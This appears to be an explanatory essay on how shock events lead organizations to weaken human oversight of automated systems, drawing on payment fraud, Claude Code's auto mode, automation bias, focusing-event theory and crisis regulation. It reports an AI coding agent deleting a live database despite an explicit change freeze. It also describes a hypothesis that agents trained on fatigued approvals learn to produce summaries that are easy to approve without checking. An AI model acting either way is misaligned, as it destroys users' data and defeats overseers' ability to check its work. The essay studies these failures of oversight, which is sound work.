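# How shock events drive organizations to remove human oversight from automated systems

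## What counts as a shock and as removing human oversight

Human oversight of an automated system is a person's real ability to examine, stop or reverse what the system does. Banks, online platforms, armed forces and benefit agencies all depend on it to some degree. A shock event is a sudden, conspicuous incident or disruption that makes an organization reconsider how it works, sometimes including its use of human oversight. After a shock, some organizations have more people check the system, while others conclude that people were the weak point and let the system act alone. Political scientists use focusing-event theory to study the broader pattern in which a sudden harmful event opens the way for change. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people judge risk and how well they supervise automation.

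Fortune (2024) reported that an employee of the design firm Arup transferred HK$200 million after a video call in which a fraudster posed as the company's finance chief using a deepfake, a synthetic video or voice that imitates a real person. After such a fraud, a company has to decide whether people should keep approving payments or software should take over. A person is well placed to call the finance chief and check the request, though the employee's mistake may seem to favor software.

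### One payment, four arrangements

If the company's software receives an instruction to send $400,000 to a supplier's new bank account, the outcome depends on where in the process the company has placed the person.

| Arrangement | What happens to the $400,000 |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The software prepares the transfer and holds it until a manager approves. |
| Human on the loop | The software sends the transfer by itself while an officer watches and can intervene. |
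| Full automation | The software checks and sends the transfer. Nobody approves or watches it before it takes effect. |
| Nominal oversight | A manager must click "approve" but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. |

When a person moves from in the loop to on the loop, they watch the system instead of making each decision, and people are poor at watching for long periods. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes US investigations of crashes involving cars with driver assistance. In many of these crashes, the autopilot handed control to the driver, who was nominally supervising the car, less than one second before impact. The officer watching payments also has too little time to intervene if the bank settles transfers instantly. Watching counts as oversight only if someone has time to stop the transfer or can get the money back afterward.

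Someone can still be responsible for a fully automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a further position, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a scale of autonomy for software security. At its top level, people learn of an action afterwards or not at all, but a named owner still answers for the result. Such responsibility matters for the organization as a whole, but it does not protect the $400,000, which nobody sees in time.

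Nominal oversight is the hardest arrangement to spot from outside because the approval step is still there. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight" and also include missing expertise and missing incentives among its defects. The EU's AI Act gives a useful standard for real oversight. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. A manager who has 300 payments to clear by five o'clock and sees only an amount and a green tick can do very little of this.

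### Ways of taking the person out

Deleting the approval step is the most open method. The written procedure changes, someone signs the change, and an auditor can find the date.

Raising an approval threshold is a less visible way to remove human oversight. A company that required managers to approve every payment above $50,000 could raise the limit to $500,000. Under its policy, managers still approve large payments, but a $400,000 payment now goes out without a manager seeing it.

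An organization can cut staff or review time without even changing the threshold. If one manager now does the work of three, the written procedure stays the same. Ghanem would not count that manager as oversight unless the time allowed for a decision exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs.

A company can also change the default from "wait" to "act". Suppose a payment used to lapse if nobody approved it by the end of the day, and now it goes out. The manager has the same controls and authority as before, but doing nothing now approves the payment.

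Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, is a recent example of a changed default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program used to ask its user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would stop asking each time. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking. Users can also restore the old behaviour. Anthropic gave test results as its reason for the change and cited no accident as the trigger.

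### Why a reviewer can be present and not check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it. A manager makes an error of omission by not checking a fraudulent transfer because a company's payment software raised no alarm. An error of commission is following the software's bad advice, such as by confirming its wrongful block on a genuine supplier.

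The effect can be large even among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with the help of AI ratings, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the ratings were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

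Lower accuracy could partly reflect harder cases, so researchers also use a stricter measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure as the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. The same paper finds mixed evidence on time pressure, so although a real check requires extra time, extra time may not be enough to produce one.

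A second reviewer doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight either. Hoffmann describes the case of an English test that immigrants took to qualify for British visas. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else, and two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. ETS should have stopped the process on seeing a rate that high. Instead, the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably contributed, along with anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first answer one sees. It is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

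The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. *Trusting the Tool* describes one remedy with experimental support, making people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. The AI Act has a weaker requirement, that providers help overseers stay aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law's focus on providers does too little about design and working context, which also cause the bias. Knowing about the bias also doesn't reduce the workload of a manager with 300 payments left.

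The employee in the deepfake fraud trusted a face and a voice, and no program had recommended the payment, so automation bias does not explain the fraud. The bias becomes a risk afterwards if the company installs a deepfake detector and its staff treat the absence of an alarm as enough reason to approve a payment.

### Three kinds of shock, four responses

Three kinds of shock matter here: a person is deceived or makes an error, a machine fails, or there is more work than the available staff can review. The third kind happens when cases surge or staff are absent, as when an epidemic sends most of the payments team home. These shocks influence managers differently. Fraud makes people look unreliable, and a malfunction does the same for machines. A staff shortage discredits neither, but it can still make automation look like the only way to keep working.

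The company that lost $400,000 can add human checks, such as a second approver or a call to a phone number already on file. It can add a machine check and keep the manager's decision, or replace the manager's check with the machine's. It can also change nothing, which is sensible if the existing controls were sound and the loss was rare. Replacing the manager's check removes human oversight immediately, but adding a machine check may also remove it gradually if managers come to approve whatever the software lets through.

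Some responses fall into more than one category. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor made the separation of test data from live data automatic and improved its means of restoring lost work, which are technical limits on the machine. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, which returns the decision to act to a person.

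Cases in which an organization changed nothing after a shock are the hardest to find. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, a large public collection of AI incidents, depends on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing ones. Anyone who looks for dramatic reactions to famous shocks will find them, even if such reactions are uncommon.

### Erosion without a shock

Oversight also erodes without a shock. Ghanem gives two reasons: people gradually stop checking a system that is usually right, and once the machine can finish a task in seconds, human approval becomes the slowest step, so someone removes it. Removing approval also has a commercial reward. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

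Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them, which the industry calls approval fatigue. Over months they also lose practice in the underlying work and the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on user approvals, approvals given out of fatigue count as successes, and the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. They argue that learning how far to trust agents is harder than it was with search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a chain of actions that the user must follow as it happens. The feedback loop remains a hypothesis, but there is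 now quantitative data on approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most commands are harmless, and Kasneci and Kasneci caution that near-universal approval can mean either that the system works well or that the review is a formality. An Anthropic experiment helps distinguish the two. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions that each included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may catch more, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less at stake. Users also reject 39% of the overall plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single actions, which suggests that they look more closely when a decision matters more.

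Users also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, which fits the move from being in the loop to being on the loop. It is weaker evidence that watching catches danger, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much.

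The move away from human oversight can reverse. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. The share that let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July and 56% in August. Two surveys a month apart cannot establish a trend, but the drop is evidence against the idea that firms only ever loosen control.

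### When a shock has made a decision worse

Companies also remove approval steps without a shock, so one that automates its payments a month after a fraud may not have done so because of the fraud. To attribute the change to the fraud, we need to estimate what the company would have done without it. Plans and contracts from before the incident help, as do comparisons with similar companies that had no incident. Timing alone can mislead. For example, if a firm's programmers stopped approving commands in late August 2026, days after an unrelated loss of data, the cause may have been Anthropic's new default.

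One also has to show that the change reduced real oversight, since some approval steps are only nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest checking this before the change by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, timing the reviews, and recording how often reviewers overrule the machine. If managers were catching only one fraudulent payment in twenty, removing their review reduced oversight very little.

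The final condition is that a careful analysis, using what the managers could have known at the time, would have advised against the change. Whether losses followed does not prove the decision right or wrong. Ghanem offers five properties to weigh: how much harm a wrong action does, whether anyone can undo it, how fast it must happen, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. Ghanem wrote them for software security, but they also apply to the $400,000 payment. A person should still have to approve it, because the sum is large, recovery is doubtful, a fraudster may have written the instruction, and a supplier can usually wait an hour. For a $40 refund that the company can reclaim next week, the same properties favour removing the approver, even before anyone has worked out what the fraud, the delays and the staff would cost. Anthropic similarly made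 automatic review the default in its own product but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

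## How a shock opens the way for solutions already on offer

A company that has just lost $400,000 to fraud usually has proposed solutions to consider already. The head of security may have asked for automated payment screening two budgets ago, and a vendor may have been offering it for even longer. The loss gives the company a reason to listen to both. Political scientists have studied this sequence in governments for about forty years and often find that a crisis revives an old proposal instead of producing a new one.

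### Problems, solutions and politics

The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarize his theory as three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains the solutions people have proposed. The politics stream consists of who is in office, what interest groups prefer and what politicians believe the public mood is. The streams run mostly independently, so specialists can refine a solution for years while nobody in power has a reason to adopt it.

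A policy window is the short period in which someone can join a problem, a solution and favorable politics. Kingdon called the people who try to do so policy entrepreneurs. In the company that lost the money, the problem is the fraud, the solution is the screening software, and the politics are a frightened board and a chief executive who wants to announce a response within days. A month earlier, the board was not worried about any problem the software could solve, and a year later it may be occupied with other matters.

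Problems can gain attention gradually, through worsening statistics or reports that an existing program is failing. Kingdon thought that such problems often need a push, which can come from a focusing event, a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and decision-makers learn of at about the same time. But he also held that a focusing event must be accompanied by an idea or worry that people already have. Birkland's 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the USA Patriot Act as a model case. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, before any commission had investigated them, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years.

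### What some disasters changed and others did not

Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was loose, and included powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) narrowed it enough to measure. It defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or suggests harm could come. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get or whether anything will change.

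California's earthquakes have repeatedly led to new laws. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) lists better school construction after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and laws on hospital safety and fault zones after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. One reason is that many scientists and engineers pressed for a national earthquake program and got it in 1977, while a similar program for wind hazards came only in 2004. Another reason is that earthquake safety relies on engineering, while hurricane safety relies on limits on land use, which people dislike. Forecasts also let people prepare for a hurricane and leave, so there is less dread to motivate reform.

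The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, shows how groups mobilize around an event. Environmental groups testified more often after the spill than before and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less and spoke about spills in general. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, did no visible damage, so nuclear companies came to Congress to argue that the backup systems had worked. Birkland warns against attributing the decline of American nuclear power to the accident, since political support for the industry had collapsed by 1974.

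Aviation security after September 11 bears more closely on oversight, because the attack revealed a fairly specific weakness. The hijackers had carried weapons through screening and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. New legislation addressed both problems, but the debate also covered bomb detection, controls on airport workers and many other measures that specialists had discussed for years. Birkland had earlier assumed that an event clarifies what went wrong, and revised that view partly because of this case. In his revised view, people first propose more explanations and remedies after an event, then narrow the list as they notice which ones are too expensive or politically impossible.

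A deepfake fraud could be blamed on a careless employee, a payment limit set too high, the lack of a confirming phone call, or an inability to recognize synthetic video. Someone who sells detection software will prefer the last explanation. If the board accepts that explanation, it has already largely chosen its remedy.

Investigation could correct this, but it often comes too late or has too little influence. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), describes five common responses to disaster. Officials may change policy without investigating, produce a superficial report, make changes unrelated to the investigators' recommendations, or investigate carefully and then change nothing. They may also investigate carefully and make a suitable change, as NASA did when it required closer inspection of heat shields after the loss of the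 space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Birkland calls reports from the hastier responses "fantasy learning documents" because they present old goals as new lessons. The Department of Homeland Security, a merger of 22 agencies, opened before the September 11 commission had reported. Perrow, in *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006), judged the merger dysfunctional and thought the most effective security measures had come from outside the department.

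### When the crisis lasts for months

COVID-19 didn't fit Birkland's definition well. Officials knew of the virus before most of the public, it spread over weeks, and the harm was global. DeLeo and colleagues still found that it took over the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. They counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with case numbers for COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza. COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on mentions in both publications, although the study covers only the pandemic's first nine months.

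One proposed scheme sorts crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. The usual focusing event is a fast crisis with short-lived effects. A fast crisis with lasting effects, like the COVID-19 pandemic, can open several policy windows in succession. Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic by the autumn of 2020. Nearly all paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened rules on existing programs, and none was designed to prevent another pandemic. Congress corrected itself in one case, changing the terms of a loan program after small businesses complained.

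When an organization's reviewers are suddenly absent, the same pattern implies that managers will make a series of decisions. They first automate to keep the work going, and they can revisit the arrangement several times before the staff return. A long crisis therefore gives them more chances to learn than a fraud does, but it also gives a temporary arrangement more time to become normal. The pandemic study can't show which effect is stronger.

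Even large events may now attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared Google searches for eighteen hurricanes and found significantly less public interest in those that struck during and after the pandemic than in those before it. It is plausible that misinformation and polarization have numbed people, as the study proposes, but it compared only six storms from each period, and differences between the storms could also have affected the result.

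### From legislatures to companies

Kingdon based the three streams on the "garbage can model" of organizations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In their model, people drift in and out of decisions and only partly understand how their own methods work. People who have attended meetings about security incidents may recognize this, which is some reason to expect Kingdon's theory to apply to companies too.

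The theory fits companies badly in several ways, though. Congress needs majorities in two chambers to pass a law, whereas a board or a single executive can remove an approval step in an afternoon. A company's politics stream consists of budgets, careers, insurers and regulators rather than elections and the national mood. Birkland's requirement that everyone learn of the event at the same time often fails too, because a defrauded company usually knows first and may tell nobody. Researchers can count hearings and speeches in Congress, but they seldom see board minutes, so most of the evidence for the theory comes from institutions that decide more slowly and more publicly than companies do.

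Opposition is weaker inside a company too. The oil industry could send witnesses to Congress, but the payments staff who know what their approval step catches may not be in the meeting where the company decides to abolish it. After a fraud, their objections may also look self-interested.

Companies in a crisis tell stories about causes, as politicians do. In Birkland's examples, people blamed the Alaskan spill on an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference, while the restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers and the airline ValuJet blamed its contractor. Blaming an outsider protects the company, but it also affects the remedy, because a firm that blames its supplier has less reason to examine its own procedures.

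The vendors and internal advocates who hold a solution ready for the board resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, but a later term, "instrument constituency", describes them better. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons used it in a 2014 article on emissions trading for the people and organizations that gather around a policy tool and sustain it. Economists, consultants, exchanges and officials had built careers and businesses on emissions trading, so they had an interest in its spread. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett developed the point in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016). Members of an instrument constituency are loyal to the tool and look for problems to attach it to, whereas people who care mainly about a problem may accept any tool that works.

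The vendors of fraud-detection software, the consultants who install it, the engineers who built a version in-house and the managers who staked a budget on it all have an interest in promoting it. Cybersecurity vendors have a similar interest when they argue that attacks now move too fast for people. Specialists with such an interest may still recommend the same tool repeatedly because it works, as earthquake engineers did. But their interest gives a board reason to ask whether they would have proposed the same product after a different incident, and whether they can name an incident for which it would be the wrong answer.

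Human checks also have supporters, including auditors, regulators and sometimes unions. But the simplest checks, such as a phone call to the finance chief, may have no one selling them, because vendors earn little from them. If well-funded advocates are better at keeping a proposal ready, companies will tend to respond to shocks by buying products rather than adding procedures. This is an inference from the theory, and the studies of governments do not test it.

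### Policy regret and the range of responses

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) provide the most systematic comparison of responses in *Policy Shock*, which covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. They found responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a presentation from the same project, adds changes of personnel, heavier penalties and funding for research on new technology. A company can respond in most of these ways too. It can dismiss the employee, monitor more payments, lower the approval threshold, reorganize the finance department or buy software. Only some reorganizations and software purchases remove human oversight.

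We can't learn from the volume how often a shock produces any change, because the editors chose cases in which some regulatory change had followed, as they say in their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*. They name mass shootings in the United States as crises that may have produced little new regulation, and the 1990 US program against acid rain as a regulation that needed no crisis.

*Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) uses "policy regret" to mean the feeling after a crisis that decision-makers had underestimated a risk and done too little about it. People come to believe that the faults should have been known and corrected in advance, and this belief tends to accompany a desire for large reforms. The feeling may be accurate, as after Hurricane Katrina, when investigators found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for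 standard hurricanes rather than the most severe ones. But regret can also follow a sound decision that turned out badly, and a vivid incident can distort people's estimate of the risk.

The explosion of the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in April 2010 produced both symbolic and practical reforms. *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's chapter in the volume, traces how quickly attention rose and fell. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March and over 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its earlier trend. In March 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite priority by 15 percentage points. Opinion moved toward the environment during the spill, but by March 2011 those favoring growth led by 18 points.

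About a month after the explosion, the government announced that it would split up the agency that leased offshore tracts, regulated drilling and collected the revenue. The stated aim was to separate the people who permit drilling from those who police its safety. Earlier reformers had proposed more consolidation because they worried about uncollected royalties. Carrigan concludes that the split changed little in how the staff worked together, but defends it with the unusual argument that a symbolic reform satisfies the demand for action without committing anyone to a policy they will regret when attention fades.

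A less conspicuous but more substantial reform came in October 2010, when the regulator made safety-management plans compulsory for offshore operators. The oil industry's association had already written the recommended practice, and the regulator had begun work on a rule in 2006. Here too, the spill led the regulator to adopt a solution that was already on offer.

Carrigan's defense of symbolic action only partly applies to companies. After a fraud, a company might well gain time by forming a committee or renaming a department, but not by deleting an approval step, because the next fraudulent transfer can go out the same day.

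### Is haste the price of reform?

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues against legislating in a crisis. She examines two American laws: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Romano argues that legislators who want to be re-elected must be seen to act, even though nobody yet understands what happened. They therefore adopt proposals that advocates have already prepared, often for some other problem.

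Sarbanes-Oxley required independent audit committees, limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. Advocates had promoted these measures for some time, and according to Romano, the academic literature offered little evidence that they improved performance or prevented audit failures. Dodd-Frank ran to 848 pages and required 400 sets of rules and 87 studies. Within a year, regulators had missed 104 of its rulemaking deadlines. Congress rarely reopens a law, so mistakes last. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one costly audit requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley.

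Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law." *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes major financial laws as products of crises, adopted with little information, filled with ready-made solutions and hard to repeal. It proposes giving such laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to reconsider them, and letting regulators grant waivers and run small experiments.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, answered this line of criticism in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). In Coffee's account, investors are many and scattered, and each has little reason to lobby, while the financial industry is organized and lobbies all the time. The industry wins in normal years, and reformers can overcome it only when a crisis makes the public pay attention, so waiting for calm and better information usually means no reform. Coffee expected regulation to weaken as attention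 faded, and thought that expiry dates would help the industry get rid of what was left.

Romano and Coffee agree about much of what happens after a crisis, but they disagree about what would happen if no law were passed in response. Romano thinks a better law would pass later, while Coffee thinks there would usually be no law. Romano (2024) reports that financial crises are associated with legislation, and that laws passed in their wake have a significantly different regulatory impact from those passed in ordinary times. Both findings would also hold if Coffee were right. The conditions in which a law passed are also weak evidence about its content, because a proposal that waited ten years for a crisis may have been scrutinized throughout that time. A prominent group of scholars nevertheless reasons from one to the other, according to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021).

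Some evidence from oil spills supports Coffee. Eisner (2014), in *Crisis, Policy Learning, and the Emergence of a Regime*, reports that the United States had a spill of more than a million gallons in every year but one from 1973 to 1990. Between 1991 and 2009, after Congress had passed a law in response to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, spills that large occurred in only two years. Other things also changed in those decades, and the *Deepwater Horizon* spill followed in 2010, but it would be hard to call the law a failure.

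Both sides' arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to a company. A board does not need a public outcry to defeat an industry lobby, so it can usually wait a month for an investigation while a temporary check protects its payments. A security team that has failed for years to get a budget will find Coffee's argument more convincing. Romano's worry about permanence depends on American checks and balances, whereas a board can, in principle, reverse its decision at its next meeting.

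### Positive train control

Congress ordered a safety measure for American railroads after a shock, and the regulator itself produced figures on that measure. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing twenty-five people. Federal investigators found that text messages had distracted the commuter train's engineer. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16, thirty-four days after the crash. It required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic cargo. The system monitors a train's position and speed and brakes automatically if the engineer fails to obey a signal or slow down in time.

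The proposal was old, so the response within thirty-four days was less panicked than it looks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had called for automatic train control since a collision in 1969 and had put it on its list of most-wanted improvements in 1990. Both chambers of Congress had also passed rail-safety bills before the Chatsworth collision. The crash made the issue more urgent and ended the delay, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

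In its final rule of January 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over twenty years, depending on the discount rate, and safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. The estimated costs were roughly twenty times the safety benefits. The agency thought that railroads might also gain from smoother operations, but the railroads disputed this.

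A rough calculation gives a similar result. The safety board later counted 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people, or about six a year. At that rate, the system could save about 120 lives over twenty years. US transport officials then valued preventing one death at $6 million, which puts the benefit at $720 million before discounting. Preventing injuries and damage to trains would add to that, but it would have to add about $8.8 billion for the total to reach $9.5 billion.

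Haste led to a 2015 deadline that most railroads could not meet and a set of required routes that the regulator narrowed in 2012. Railroads had to make their positive train control systems work on one another's tracks and find radio spectrum for them. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with extensions possible to 2020, and in December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. Before the work was finished, eight people died when a train took a curve too fast in Philadelphia in 2015, and three died in a similar derailment near DuPont, Washington, in 2017. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented both accidents.

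The number of accidents it has prevented since then is harder to establish. When a train brakes in time, there is no accident to investigate, and many of the trains stopped automatically would have come to no harm anyway. The historical rate of about six deaths a year is a better guide than a count of automatic stops, though traffic and other safety measures have changed.

Based on the regulator's figures, a careful analysis would have advised against a mandate of this size on this schedule, and might have favored starting with the busiest passenger lines. Coffee could reply that the safety board had been asking for positive train control for forty years and that the realistic alternative was more waiting. But the engineer still drives the train under positive train control, and the system intervenes when the engineer fails to act. The case can therefore show how haste affects a safety decision,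 but it gives no evidence about removing human oversight. The equivalent in the payments department would be to keep requiring a manager's approval and add software that can halt a transfer after the manager has approved it.

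## How one vivid incident changes the estimate of risk

American rail regulators had decades of accident records when they estimated what positive train control was worth. A board that has just lost $400,000 may have only that loss and whatever its members remember reading about frauds elsewhere. If the board commits to a few assumptions, it can use statistics to work out fairly definitely how much one loss should change its estimate of the risk. Psychologists have found several reasons why people change their estimates by more than that, although some of the best-known evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

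### Judging by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask", and people apparently took that ease as a sign of frequency. Offering money for accuracy made no difference. FORRT's public record of replication attempts, in its entry *Availability*, lists a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 people.

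Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. A manager who watched a colleague wire money to a fake finance chief will remember it for years, but will remember almost none of the genuine payments sent the same week.

A fraud loss at their own company or a friend's may raise managers' estimates of the risk more than news of a famous deepfake fraud, such as the one at Arup. This inference comes from studies of how people judge causes of death, none of which tested how managers judge fraud. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Newspapers had the same slant, reporting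 homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides though homicides were 23% rarer, so news coverage seemed to explain the errors. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed these data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The slant in the media appeared in all three countries, but the matching slant in people's estimates appeared only in the American data. Further analysis suggested that people relied on deaths in their own social circle more than on the news. The reanalysis compared rankings of causes, which could hide smaller distortions.

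### Ignoring the probability

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people give very little thought to how unlikely it is. In one experiment, researchers described cancer from arsenic in drinking water in vivid terms, and people offered about the same amount to eliminate the risk even when it was ten times larger. In another, people asked for as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. Sunstein sees the same pattern in public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax.

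A more accurate count of frauds can correct an estimate inflated by availability, but it does little to counter probability neglect. A 5% yearly chance of losing $400,000 is an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and a 0.5% chance reduces that to $2,000. A frightened board might pay the same amount to eliminate either risk, in which case a more accurate estimate of the probability would not change its decision.

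*Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities* argues that companies and governments also tend to neglect probability, partly because they answer to frightened individuals and partly because they have the same tendency themselves. It calls the excessive precautions that follow "action bias". However, the experiments tested individuals thinking about harm to their own bodies, which is a different situation from a finance committee discussing payments.

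### How one incident becomes six opinions

Fear can also spread through a group when hardly anyone in it has new information. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible as more people express it. Some people repeat the belief because they assume others know something they don't. Others privately doubt it but go along to protect their standing.

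Kuran and Sunstein wrote about public pressure on regulators, but their argument also applies to a meeting. After the fraud, a director declares that staff can no longer recognize a fake voice. A colleague with no opinion takes the director's confidence as evidence. The head of payments knows that staff stopped several similar attempts last year, but keeps quiet because mentioning it would sound like an excuse. By the end of the meeting, six people appear to agree, all on the basis of the same incident.

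People with an agenda can start such a cascade deliberately by publicizing a vivid case, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs use a crisis. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns sometimes do good, since the public may have been ignoring a real danger. They propose protecting civil servants from sudden mass demands and building an accessible scientific database, so that people depend less on popular impressions. A company could keep a similar record by logging attempted frauds, including those that staff stopped.

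Their argument is difficult to test because, from the outside, a cascade looks very much like a group of people who each thought about the matter and reached the same correct conclusion.

### Firms the hurricane missed

The best evidence that managers overreact comes from hurricanes. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied 15 storms between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage. For each storm, they compared the change in cash held by firms headquartered just outside the damaged counties with the change at firms farther away. Companies hold cash partly for emergencies, so a change in their holdings gives some indication of how worried their managers are.

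Hurricanes suit this purpose because a near miss reminds managers of the danger without giving them new information about how often hurricanes strike. The number of hurricanes striking the US mainland has shown no trend since 1850, and Dessaint and Matray found that a nearby hurricane did not make another more likely over the next two years.

The neighboring firms increased their cash holdings anyway. The increase peaked two to three quarters after the storm at about 1.1% of total assets, or roughly $15 million per firm, and had disappeared within two years. Mentions of hurricane risk in the firms' regulatory filings rose and fell in the same way, peaking at 62% above their usual low level. Firms reacted to their first and second near misses, but not to later ones.

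The cautious firms earned 0.4% a year on their cash while Treasury bills paid 4.1%. Investors also valued an extra dollar of cash at these firms 29 cents less than at a distant firm, which cost shareholders about $3.2 million per company.

Disruption from the nearby hurricane is unlikely to explain why neighboring firms held more cash, because their sales and investment did not change. Firms that were vulnerable to hurricanes but hundreds of miles from the storm also raised their cash holdings, as did American firms in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad.

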